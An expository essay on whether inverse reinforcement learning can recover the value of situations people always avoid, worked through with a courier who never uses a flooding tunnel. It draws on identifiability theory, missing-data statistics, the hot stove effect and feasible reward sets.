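# Can Value Learning Recover Preferences About Situations People Always Avoid?

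## How values are inferred from behaviour, and what behaviour leaves out

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or judgements, so that a machine can act on it. Economists have estimated preferences from observed choices since at least the 1970s. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced a version for machines, called inverse reinforcement learning, which observes someone who is roughly good at getting what they want and infers a set of goals that would explain what they do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that they have arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade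 off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

People avoid some situations altogether, so a log of their behaviour contains nothing about what they would do or prefer in those situations. We call a situation always-avoided if it could arise but no one in the data ever enters it. Can anyone still work out how good or bad such a situation is?

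For example, a courier drives to a depot each morning and can take a main road, a side road, or a tunnel that floods. Over 1,000 mornings, the courier has used both roads but never entered the tunnel.

### Reward and value

The standard model of such a courier, a Markov decision process, starts from a set of situations (at the fork, in the tunnel, at the depot) and the actions available in each. A transition rule gives the probability of each situation that might come next. For example, the tunnel leads to the depot on a dry day and to standing water on a wet one. A reward function gives each situation, or each action in a situation, a number for how good it is in itself. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. At 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if one step away and 8.1 if two. The courier's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.

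Reward is easy to confuse with value. The value of a situation is its own reward plus the discounted rewards expected to follow from it, and the same goes for an action:

value of an action = its reward now + discount factor × expected value of the next situation

Suppose the main road is dull to drive, with a reward of 1, but gets the courier in early, which brings a reward of 10 one step later. The main road's value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The side road is prettier, with a reward of 3.5, but the later arrival brings only 5, so its value is 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8. The courier mostly takes the main road because of the early arrival, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that the courier enjoys driving on it more than on the side road.

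Kang (2026) writes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that behaviour directly reveals which actions look better than others in the same situation, but not how much of their appeal is immediate reward and how much is what comes after. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of a woman who gets a flu vaccination. A naive algorithm might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu.

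### The noisy choice rule

A courier who maximised value exactly would take the main road every single morning. This courier takes the side road on about one morning in eight, and a model that gives the side road a probability of zero fails on the first of those mornings. So most of the field uses a softer rule, in which better options are more likely but never certain. The probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a noise scale:

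probability of option a = exp(value of a / noise scale) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all options

If the noise scale is 1 and we leave out the tunnel for now, the main road has a weight of exp(10), about 22,026, and the side road has a weight of exp(8), about 2,981. The courier therefore takes the main road with probability 22,026 / 25,007, or about 88%, and the side road about 12% of the time. Over 1,000 mornings, that is roughly 881 on the main road and 119 on the side road. As the noise scale shrinks towards zero, the courier approaches always taking the main road, and as it grows, the choice approaches 50/50.

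Economists call this rule the logit. Machine-learning researchers call it softmax or Boltzmann rationality, and they use it well beyond route choice, including in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system against a model fitted to human judgements. They use this formula partly because it is convenient, but *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) also gives a set of axioms that only this formula satisfies. One axiom requires that the relative appeal of two options not depend on which other options are available. For the courier, this means that the main road is about 7.4 times as popular as the side road however good or bad the tunnel is, and even if it is closed. So if the rule holds, the split between 881 and 119 contains no information about the tunnel, and the only relevant entry in the log is the count of zero trips through it.

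The source of the noise can be interpreted in different ways. In the economists' version, the courier picks the best option every morning, but which option is best depends on things the analyst cannot see, such as a headache or a traffic bulletin on the radio. In the machine-learning version, the courier randomises, as if keeping options open were worth something in itself. Kang proves that the two versions predict exactly the same distribution of situations and actions when their noise scales match, so nobody could tell them apart from a log of behaviour. Different interpretations can still imply different things about a rare event. If the courier one day drove into the tunnel, the economists would suppose there was a good reason that morning, while someone who treats the noise as error would call it a mistake.

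The rule is a simplification however it is interpreted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges its practical and theoretical appeal but argues that accurate inference about people needs richer models of how they fall short of choosing perfectly. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but relying on it is risky when the choices are very different from those analysts used to fit it.

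### Estimation and identification

Value learning faces two different problems, estimation and identification. Estimation is the problem of having too little data. After 1,000 mornings, the standard error of the main road's share is about one percentage point, and after 100,000 it would be about a tenth of a point. Identification is the problem that remains even with unlimited data. The economist Tjalling Koopmans made this distinction in 1949, in a passage that *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes. He suggested supposing that we know the full probability distribution behind the observations, then asking what is still in doubt. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, determine its value. It is partially identified if they only narrow it to a range or a set.

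Even for the two roads, the observed choices don't uniquely determine the values. Under the noisy choice rule, the logarithm of the ratio between the roads' shares equals the gap between their values divided by the noise scale. Here that logarithm is 2. If the noise scale is 1, values of 10 and 8 fit, but so do 110 and 108, or 2 and 0. If the noise scale is 5, the gap is 10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that commonly used choice models simply assume a noise scale of 1, and that nobody can identify it without some reward known in advance. The courier's values of 10 and 8 therefore depend on two conventions, one for the zero point and one for the noise scale.

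Rewards are even harder to infer from choices that unfold over time. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that n situations with k actions in each have n × k unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so even a perfectly known policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which is n too few. They prove that the policy leaves n numbers undetermined, because for any values assigned to the n situations, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. Their proof assumes that the analyst already knows the transition rule, the discount factor and the noise scale.

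A common remedy is to assume the reward of one action in every situation and solve for the other rewards. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous". A wrong assumption can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when the surroundings change.

The tunnel adds a further difficulty because a zero in the log could mean either that the courier happened not to enter it in this sample or that the courier would never enter it. Under the noisy choice rule, only the first is possible. If the tunnel has a value of 0, the rule gives it a probability of about 1 in 25,000. A courier who drove every day would then enter it about once in 68 years, so 1,000 mornings without a visit are no surprise. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove more generally that when choice is noisy in this way, the set of paths that can occur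 is the same for every bounded reward function, so the courier's dislike of the tunnel alone, however strong, cannot make the trip impossible.

In principle, one could estimate the tunnel's value from the frequency of tunnel trips, but at a value of −20 one would wait about twelve trillion mornings for a single trip. The calculation also assumes that an exponential curve holds for events nobody has ever observed.

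A true "never" needs a different explanation, such as exact optimisation or a physical barrier. Cao and colleagues point out that an exact optimiser typically uses a single action in each situation, so every other action goes unseen forever (including the side road, in the courier's case). Alternatively, the city might lock the tunnel gate before the courier's shift begins. In either case, records from another million mornings would still contain no tunnel trips. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that one can change the rewards at will on paths that never occur without changing the behaviour. Similarly, Rawat and Rust report that a popular family of algorithms, which match the expert's pattern of visits, leaves values unidentified outside the situations and actions that the expert visits. We can still infer that the tunnel is no better than the main road if the courier optimises exactly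 and knows the routes, but we can't infer even that from a locked gate.

Real people may fit neither model. For example, a courier who wavers between two roads but never considers the tunnel is a noisy chooser between the roads and closer to an absolute refuser when it comes to the tunnel.

### Why a machine might end up in the tunnel

Copying people is enough only when a machine does what they already do, in the same places and by the same means. It quickly fails elsewhere, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that reaches an intersection the expert never visited. Inferring a reward function is supposed to help in such cases, so situations people always avoid are close to the method's main use.

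A machine may have different abilities from the person it learns from. A delivery robot sealed against water could drive through the tunnel without facing most of what kept the courier out, but it might face dangers the courier never had to think about. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A robot whose learned reward depended on the details of its training conditions failed completely. Another, trained with a method that tries to separate the goal from those details, developed a new crawling gait.

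The surroundings may also change, as when roadworks close the main road or a car that learned its values from city drivers goes out to the countryside, where traffic follows other patterns. Two reward functions that predict identical behaviour in the city can predict different behaviour on country lanes. Cao and colleagues show that watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can remove this ambiguity and identify the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines which environments to choose. These results assume that people choose noisily and eventually try every action in every situation, so they don't help with a tunnel that stays shut in both environments.

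The courier weighed up three routes, but a planning program can search many thousands, and it will pick the one with the highest inferred value even if that value is little better than a guess. If the learning algorithm happened to fill in the missing value for the tunnel as 11, the program would send a van through the tunnel.

De Font-Reaulx argues that the problem grows with a system's capability. People care about many outcomes towards which they have never shown any attitude. De Font-Reaulx would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, for instance, but has never had to run away from one. A program that only picks the next song needs to be right about a narrow range of outcomes. The more a system can bring about, the more of these undemonstrated values it has to get right, and it has the least precedent to learn from when the outcomes are far-fetched catastrophes.

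### Three questions about the tunnel

What someone needs to know about the tunnel depends on how they plan to use the answer. The least demanding question is whether the tunnel is worse than the alternatives. If a machine can always take one of the roads, it is enough to know that the tunnel is worse.

It is harder to infer how much worse the tunnel is, and this matters as soon as both roads are shut. Suppose that happens one morning, and staying at home has a value of −50. The machine should drive through the tunnel if the tunnel's value is 0, but stay at home if it is −1,000. An exact optimiser with both roads open would have produced the same 1,000 mornings in either case.

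Even the exact value of entering the tunnel would not be enough to rank the outcomes inside it, such as a dry passage, a stalled van, ruined parcels or a trapped driver. That value is an average over what might happen next. Without discounting, a value of 3 could come from an even chance of 9 or −3, or from a certain 3. If a machine is already in the tunnel because the water rose or it misread a sign, knowing that it should have taken the main road does not help it choose between saving the van and saving the parcels.

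## Finding out why a situation never appears in the data

Anyone who wants to estimate the tunnel's value to a person should first write down why it is missing from the log. The log looks the same whether the person refuses the tunnel every day or finds its gate locked, but only a refusal is evidence about that value. The statistician Donald Rubin gave this advice in 1976, when analysts commonly assumed that data went missing by pure chance, urging statisticians to "explicitly consider the process that causes missing data far more often". Mohan and Pearl (2019) quote him in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, where they review a way to draw that process as a diagram.

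### Three classes of missing data

Rubin sorted missing data into three classes, based on what affects the probability that a value is missing. Suppose the courier's phone shows a prompt for a score out of 10 after every drive, and on many mornings the courier doesn't enter one. Let O be 1 if the courier enters a score that morning and 0 otherwise.

Scores are missing completely at random if the probability that O = 1 is the same every morning, regardless of the drive. An app that crashes on one morning in ten, for reasons unrelated to the drive, would cause such gaps. The remaining scores are a smaller but unbiased sample.

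Scores are missing at random if the probability that O = 1 depends only on things that are on record for every morning. Say the courier dislikes typing in the rain, and the weather office has data for all 1,000 mornings. Wet mornings then have more gaps, but among the wet mornings the missing scores are on average no better or worse than the ones on the phone. (Several statisticians have complained about the name, since the gaps are random only within each kind of weather.)

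Scores are missing not at random if the probability that a score is missing still depends on the unseen score after the analyst accounts for everything on record. This would happen if couriers arrived angry after a bad drive and swiped the question away, because low scores would then be the most likely to be missing in both wet and dry conditions.

An analyst can correct the average in the rain example. Suppose 800 mornings are dry and 200 are wet, dry drives average a score of 8 and wet drives a 3, and the courier scores 80% of the dry drives but only 20% of the wet ones. The phone then holds 640 dry scores and 40 wet ones. Their plain average is 7.7, but the true average over all mornings is 7. The usual correction weights each score by one divided by the chance that the courier recorded it, which gives 1.25 for a dry score and 5 for a wet one. The 40 wet scores then count as 200, and the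 weighted average is 7. The same correction would not help with the angry courier, because the weights would depend on the missing scores.

### Self-masking

Statisticians call a value self-masking when it causes its own absence from the data. Mohan and Pearl give the examples of obese students who are too embarrassed to report their weight, and of very rich and very poor people who won't reveal their income. A chatbot rating can go missing in much the same way, when a user dislikes an answer and closes the window without rating it.

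Avoiding a situation because it is bad is an extreme case of self-masking. Some obese students still answer a school survey, but nobody visits a tunnel if it is bad enough.

Ceriscioli, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data*, distinguish direct self-masking from a mediated kind, in which a value affects its own missingness through another variable. The tunnel is a mediated case. Water in the tunnel gives the courier a low opinion of it, perhaps through a colleague's warning, and that opinion keeps the courier out. The opinion may also be wrong, so the courier may avoid a tunnel that isn't bad.

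### What a missingness graph can settle

Mohan and Pearl represent these examples as missingness graphs. Each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and every incomplete variable gets an extra node for whether its value is on record. In the rain example, arrows run from weather to score and from weather to O, the node for whether the score is on record. In the angry courier example, an arrow runs directly from score to O.

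A quantity is recoverable if some procedure would converge on its true value as the data grew, for any data that fit the graph and leave every case some chance of appearing. Recoverability is thus the missing-data version of identification. In the rain example, the graph has no link between score and O once the weather is fixed, so:

P(score | weather) = P(score | weather, O = 1)

The right-hand side uses only scores on the phone. Multiplying it by the share of mornings with each kind of weather and adding the results gives the distribution of scores over all mornings. The arrow from score to O in the angry courier's graph blocks this step, and Mohan and Pearl show that such an arrow alone prevents any algorithm from recovering the distribution, however much data it has.

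They also found a method that works in some cases. Suppose people's incomes affect whether they report them, but everyone's work experience is on file and affects reporting only through income. Among people who do report, say that 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners are experienced. Those rates also hold for people who don't report. If half the whole population is experienced, the share of high earners, p, must satisfy 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is 40%. The method needs some reports from both income groups. For the tunnel, rainfall might serve the same purpose as work experience, but only if enough people had driven through to show how rainfall is related to good and bad trips.

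Zhang, Dashti and colleagues (2023), in *Recoverability and Estimation of Causal Effects Under Typical Multivariable Missingness Mechanisms*, studied ten graphs of missing data typical of epidemiology, using the effect of adolescent cannabis use on later mental health as their example. They could recover the effect when no incomplete variable caused its own missingness. They conjecture that the effect can't be recovered when the outcome caused its own missingness, although they have no proof for two of the graphs. In their simulations, good methods of filling in missing values did well in many settings but failed when the outcome caused its own missingness. They advise researchers in that position to bring in outside information and check how much the estimate changes. One way economists do this is with James Heckman's correction, which models who enters the sample together with the outcome.

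### When the chance of observation is zero

Reweighting also needs positivity, the condition that every case of interest has some chance of appearing in the data. Suppose the courier never scores a wet drive. The weight for a wet score is then one divided by zero, which is undefined, and there are no wet scores to apply it to. The true average over all mornings is 6.4 if wet drives average 0 and 8.4 if they average 10, but the phone would hold the same scores either way. Mohan and Pearl include positivity in their definition of recoverability because otherwise "masked cases can be arbitrary", though they know of exceptions.

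A tiny chance of entering the tunnel is nearly as bad in practice as no chance. If the courier entered it on one morning in 25,000, that single trip would carry a weight of 25,000, so the whole estimate would depend on whether it rained that day.

Positivity can fail without self-masking. If the city keeps the gate locked because of a dispute with a contractor, the tunnel's quality has nothing to do with the missing trips, but there are still no trips to reweight. One remedy Mohan and Pearl mention is to track down a random sample of the people who didn't respond. For the tunnel, this would mean sending a driver through on randomly chosen mornings, which is reasonable if the worst outcome is a wet floor but unacceptable if the driver could be trapped.

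### Rival causes of absence

Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats avoidance as a sign of dislike. On this reading, the courier knows about the tunnel, could use it, and judges it worse than the roads. At least five other causes would also produce a log with no tunnel trips.

The trip may be impossible. If the van is three metres tall and the tunnel is two and a half, the courier can't use the tunnel, however pleasant it is. An analyst who still lists it among the courier's options will count every morning as another refusal and lower the tunnel's estimated value further.

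When a rule forbids the tunnel, its absence from the data is harder to interpret. The courier might like the tunnel but fear the fine, so the absence reflects both the tunnel's value to the courier and the penalty. The rule is little evidence of the courier's taste, but it is some evidence of danger, because cities tend to close tunnels for a reason. A machine exempt from the rule should ignore the fine but still account for the risk of flooding.

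The courier may not know the tunnel exists, perhaps because the navigation app leaves it off the map. In that case the courier has never compared it with the other routes, and its absence from the data is not evidence about their preferences. Habit is similar, except that the courier may have compared the routes once. A courier who settled on the two roads years ago and stopped thinking about it may be acting on how the tunnel was then. The 119 mornings on the side road are evidence against pure habit if they coincide with jams on the main road, but much weaker evidence if they are scattered at random.

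Finally, the courier may have a false belief about the tunnel. Suppose a dry passage is worth 12 and a flooded one −40. The courier thinks the tunnel floods on half the mornings, which would make its expected value 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−40) = −14, so the courier stays away. But the city installed pumps two years ago, and the tunnel now floods on one morning in fifty. Its true expected value is 0.98 × 12 + 0.02 × (−40), or about 11, which is higher than the main road's.

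An analyst might assume that the courier knows the real flood rate, values a dry passage at 12 and optimises exactly. The analyst could then explain the avoidance only by concluding that the courier values a flood below −88, which is more than twice as bad as the courier actually finds it. A machine that learned this figure would be far too cautious about water everywhere else in the city.

### The hot stove effect

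Experience would correct many false beliefs if people kept testing them, but avoidance stops the testing. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, by Fujikawa, illustrates it with a cat that will never again jump on a stove, even a cold one. People who overrate an option discover their mistake when they try it again, but people who underrate it stay away and don't find out. Denrell and March show that repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against options that look worse at first than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but it also means sticking longer with options that really are bad.

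Even partial avoidance can bias what a learner believes. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples twice from an option whose payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average above zero, the learner takes ten more samples, and otherwise only one. On average, the new samples shrink a first average of +1 to 1/6, but a first average of −1 only to −2/3. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative one, even though each correctly averages the payoffs they sampled. If learners stopped sampling entirely after a bad start, the same formula would give a mean of −0.235.

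More careful reasoning helps only partly. Denrell proves that ideal Bayesian learners have unbiased beliefs on average, but most of them still end up too pessimistic if they sample less after a bad start, and a minority of optimists balances the average. Observing more people doesn't necessarily help either. Denrell points out that shoppers who avoid a badly reviewed product never write the reviews that could correct its rating. Similarly, if all the couriers at a depot have heard the same false story about the tunnel, they could go on believing it indefinitely.

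In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) tested the mechanism with a computer game about beans. In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 kinds of bean three times each and decided whether to eat them. Good beans gave 10 units of energy and bad ones took 10 away, but players found out whether a bean was good only by eating it. By the end, they correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. They had learned to avoid bad beans, but they ate good ones no more often in the last round than in the first. A player who mistook a good bean for a bad one could discover the mistake only by eating it.

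People might also remember losses better than gains, which would produce the same pattern. The second experiment, with 208 students, tested this by showing some players what a refused bean would have done. The gap between good and bad beans was large for players who learned only by choosing a bean, and absent for those who saw every outcome. So missing information about refused beans explains the gap better than special attention to losses. But players also tended to judge beans they had never seen before as bad, even when they had full feedback. The tunnel resembles one of these unseen beans because the courier has never been inside.

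The effect appears only under some conditions. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) used a rigged set of opening draws to persuade people, on average, that two identical bags of balls differed. Participants then made 84 free choices between the bags. When draws seldom lost money, participants initially believed that the harmless colour was about 9 percentage points more likely from the favoured bag, and at the end they still believed it was about 7 points more likely. When losses were common, the false belief disappeared. In a separate experiment with gains and no losses, no significant false belief remained in either group. The lasting bias was small, and people kept drawing from both bags, whereas the courier avoids the tunnel entirely. These results suggest that a mistaken fear is most likely to survive when the familiar option works well most of the time, as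 the main road does.

### Values and errors of reasoning

An algorithm cannot infer both the courier's values and the courier's mistakes from behaviour without further assumptions, however much behaviour it observes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together, and any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces exactly that behaviour.

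Four accounts of the courier's behavior predict the same log. The tunnel may be bad and the courier may choose sensibly. The courier may instead love the tunnel but reliably pick the worst available option, or have no values and follow a fixed list of actions. Or the courier may get a reward of 1 for doing whatever the courier does and 0 for anything else. A second environment would not help, because all four accounts would still fit the data even if we watched the courier in every possible environment.

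Favouring simpler accounts does not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the values and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so the tunnel-lover who always errs is about as simple as the sensible courier. The fixed list is simpler still, because it contains little besides the behaviour itself. A realistic account is more complex because it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If every reward function stays possible, a machine risks at least half of the largest possible loss whatever it does.

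The argument is open to question because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, and because the claim that realistic accounts are complex is a conjecture. In a note on Armstrong's blog post explaining the result, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah cautions that the proof does not clearly extend to the simplicity penalties used in machine learning, though he finds it suggestive.

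Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about values or rationality that no observation could establish. The noisy choice rule is a strong normative assumption because it treats all error as random. A weaker assumption would be more useful for explaining why the courier avoids the tunnel, namely that the courier chooses sensibly given their beliefs, which may be false. Under this assumption, if an analyst shows the courier the real flood records and the courier starts using the tunnel, the earlier avoidance came from a false belief. Someone could object that the analyst manipulated the courier or changed what the courier wants, and nothing in the log could rule this out. Most people would still accept the false belief as the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann take frequent agreement on such judgements as a sign that people share assumptions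 they never learned from observation alone. The agreement has limits, since judgements of rationality vary between cultures and people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

Evidence about how someone decides can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in poker either to win money or to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win. The action is the same, but in one case she estimates her chances from the cards and in the other from Bob's manner. A courier who checks the flood warnings every morning is probably not acting out of habit, but that conclusion still requires an assumption about what the checking means.

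A courier who never takes the tunnel may dislike it or may believe something false about it. Both explanations predict zero trips, so an analyst can tell them apart only by assuming something about what the courier believes. This problem is much more ordinary than the possibility that the courier loves the tunnel and always chooses badly, which few analysts will worry about in practice.

### Telling the causes apart

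A situation that people always avoid has a count of zero in the data, whichever of the six causes is responsible. To tell the causes apart, the analyst needs a change in circumstances, such as a road closure, a rule change, a different vehicle or new information. The patterns below are what each cause would tend to produce on its own, but real cases may involve several causes.

| Cause of absence | What a richer log would tend to contain | What the absence implies about the tunnel's value |
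|---|---|---|
| Dislike | Some trips when both roads are badly jammed or a large enough bonus is on offer | The courier, knowing the tunnel, ranks it below the roads |
| Impossibility | No trips in this van under any conditions, but trips by smaller vehicles | Nothing |
| Prohibition | Trips that stop on the date of the rule, or occur only outside its hours; trips by exempt vehicles | The tunnel and the penalty together rank below the roads; the rule may also be evidence of danger |
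| Ignorance of the option | No trips even when the tunnel is plainly best; first trips soon after a new map or a colleague's tip | Nothing |
| Habit | Little response to jams on the usual roads either; first trips after a disruption such as a change of depot | At most, how the tunnel compared when the habit formed |
| False belief | No trips after a warning or one bad visit, even once conditions improve; regular trips after accurate news or one good passage | The value the courier expects, which may be far from the true one |

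## Calculating what avoidance alone reveals

Suppose an analyst has ruled out the locked gate, the tall van and the false belief, and concludes that the courier knows the tunnel, could use it and prefers not to. The analyst can then calculate how much evidence the absence of tunnel trips provides about the tunnel's value.

### An upper limit and no lower one

A courier who optimises exactly takes the main road, worth 10, only if nothing else at the fork is worth more. Writing out the value of entering the tunnel gives:

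reward of entering + 0.9 × expected value of what follows ≤ 10

Avoidance puts no lower bound on the tunnel's value. Values of 9 and −1,000,000 both satisfy the inequality, and another million refusals would only repeat it.

The noisy choice rule allows a tighter limit because it ties values to frequencies. With a noise scale of 1, the difference in value between two options equals the difference in the logarithms of their probabilities. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, credit the general version of this step to Hotz and Miller (1993). An upper limit on the chance of entering the tunnel therefore gives an upper limit on the value of entering.

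If the courier enters with probability p each morning, independently of other mornings, the chance of no entries in 1,000 mornings is (1 − p)^1000. This equals 5% when p is about 0.003, so 0.003 is the 95% upper limit on the chance of entry. Dividing 3 by the number of mornings gives about the same limit. The main road's share is about 0.88, and the logarithm of 0.003 / 0.88 is about −5.7. The tunnel is therefore worth at least 5.7 less than the main road, so its value is at most 4.3.

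Refusals by an exact optimiser would have given a limit of 10. The improvement to 4.3 depends on the noisy choice rule, so it is only as reliable as that rule is for very rare choices.

More data helps little, since ten times as many mornings lower the limit by only 2.3. After a million mornings, or about 2,700 years of daily deliveries, the limit would be −2.6.

The table shows why a lower limit never appears.

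| If the tunnel's value were | Chance of entry each morning | Chance of no entries in 1,000 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11% | Practically zero |
| 6 | 1.6% | About 1 in 9 million |
| 4.3 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 0 | 0.004% | 96% |
| −10 | About 1 in 550 million | 99.9998% |
| −1,000 | Practically zero | Practically 100% |

An empty log is only 1.04 times as likely if the tunnel is worth −1,000 as if it is worth 0. Someone who thought the two values equally likely beforehand should still think them almost equally likely after 1,000 mornings. A program that searches for the best-fitting value will keep lowering the tunnel's value, because each lower value fits slightly better, until it reaches whatever stopping point its designer chose. The number it reports will mostly reflect that choice.

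The figure of 4.3 also depends on the conventions for the zero point and the noise scale. Under any choice of those conventions, the tunnel falls short of the main road by at least 2.8 times as much as the side road does.

The assumption that mornings are independent matters more. If the courier thinks about the tunnel only once every five mornings, the log contains 200 decisions about it rather than 1,000, and the limit rises to 5.9. If the courier considered the tunnel once, years ago, and has since chosen only between the roads, the log reflects a single decision about the tunnel. The limit would then be about 13, which is above the value of the main road, so the analyst could not conclude that the tunnel is worse than the main road.

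### The limit covers the whole path

The limit applies to the total value of everything that follows from turning into the tunnel. A single situation along the way may be worth far more than that. For example, few people ever row across an ocean, but many might love to have done it.

Suppose there is a fire at the tunnel's entrance and a treasure one step behind it. If the fire has a reward of −100, the treasure's value, T, must satisfy −100 + 0.9T ≤ 4.3, so it can be as high as about 116. A treasure worth 110, eleven times as much as the main road, would make the whole trip worth −1, so the courier would stay out. With a fire of −1,000, the treasure could be worth up to about 1,116. If nobody knows how bad the fire is, avoidance sets no limit on the treasure's value.

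A low chance of reaching the treasure has the same effect as a high cost. If one tunnel trip in a hundred led to the treasure and the other 99 were worth nothing, the treasure could be worth up to about 478 and still be consistent with the log.

This matters when a machine can reach a situation more easily than people can. Fire would barely affect a fireproof robot, so its decision would depend on the treasure's value. The analyst can't infer a limit on that value from the courier's behaviour without also knowing how bad the fire is for the courier.

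### A formula for every reward function that fits

Cao and colleagues give a formula for all the reward functions that could lie behind a noisy policy. It takes only a few steps to derive. Under the noisy choice rule, the logarithm of an action's probability equals the action's value minus the value of the situation, divided by the noise scale. Writing the action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and solving for the reward, gives:

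f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here f(s, a) is the reward of action a in situation s, λ is the noise scale, π(a | s) is the probability of the action, γ is the discount factor and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The sum runs over all possible next situations. The function v assigns a value to each situation, and the analyst may choose it freely. This formula, their Theorem 1, gives the one reward function that fits both the policy and those values.

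The main road can serve as a check on the formula. For a noisy chooser, the value of the fork is the logarithm of the summed weights, log(25,007), or about 10.13. The logarithm of the main road's share is −0.13, and arriving early is worth 10. The formula gives −0.13 − 0.9 × 10 + 10.13 = 1, the main road's original reward.

Now suppose the analyst guesses that arriving early is worth only 5, the same as arriving late. The formula then gives the main road a reward of 5.5. In that case the courier doesn't care about arriving early and just enjoys the drive, but the split between the roads is the same.

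The analyst has one such free choice for each situation. With ten situations and three actions in each, for example, the policy supplies 20 of the 30 numbers needed and leaves 10 free.

The theorem requires every action to have a positive probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an analyst who entered the tunnel's observed share of zero would get a reward of minus infinity. Skalse and Abate (2024) remark in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in practice, most sensible algorithms would treat such an action as if it had a small positive probability. But the choice of probability then determines the answer. For the same courier behaviour, one in a thousand makes the tunnel worth 3.2, one in a million makes it −3.7, and one in a billion makes it −10.6.

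Cao and colleagues also assume that the person visits every situation repeatedly, because the analyst learns from those visits what the person does there and where each action leads. If two of the ten situations lie inside the tunnel, the analyst loses 4 of the 20 numbers, and 14 rather than 10 remain free.

When people visit a situation, their choices show the analyst how the actions compare in value, but not the overall level of those values. If people never visit the situation, the analyst can't make that comparison either. For example, there is no evidence about whether a courier stuck in rising water would save the van or the parcels. The analyst also doesn't know how likely each outcome inside the tunnel is, so assuming values for those outcomes would still not give the reward of driving in.

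### Feasible reward sets

The formula doesn't work for a courier who optimises exactly, because such a courier takes most actions with probability zero. Many more reward functions then fit the courier's behaviour. One that gives every action the same reward always fits, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues proposed that analysts describe the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the observed behaviour optimal, instead of choosing a single reward function. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) adapts this idea to analysts who have only a fixed log of data.

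The first step is to relax the definition. The 2021 version required the person's policy to be optimal in every situation, including those the person never reached. An analyst with only a log cannot check this, since nobody knows what the courier would do inside the tunnel. The new version requires only that the courier's behaviour earn as much as possible from the start of the morning onwards, so what they would do in a tunnel they never enter no longer matters.

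To check whether a reward function makes avoiding the tunnel optimal, the analyst also has to know where the tunnel leads, and a log of road trips doesn't contain that information, however long it is. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the feasible set therefore can't be learned when the data cover only some of the actions.

Two other sets are learnable. The inner set contains the reward functions that fit no matter how the untried actions would turn out, and the outer set contains those that fit for at least one way they could turn out. The true feasible set lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no learnable sets can enclose it more tightly.

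Suppose the courier always takes the main road, and the analyst knows that the tunnel is sometimes dry and sometimes flooded but doesn't know how often. Each row of the table is a different guess about what the whole trip is worth to the courier in each case.

| Dry trip | Flooded trip | Flood rates at which staying out is optimal | Where the guess belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −40 | All | Inner set |
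| 9 | −1,000,000 | All | Inner set |
| 12 | −40 | About 4% or more | Outer set only |
| 12 | 11 | None | Neither set |

Even the inner set has no lower limit, as the second row shows.

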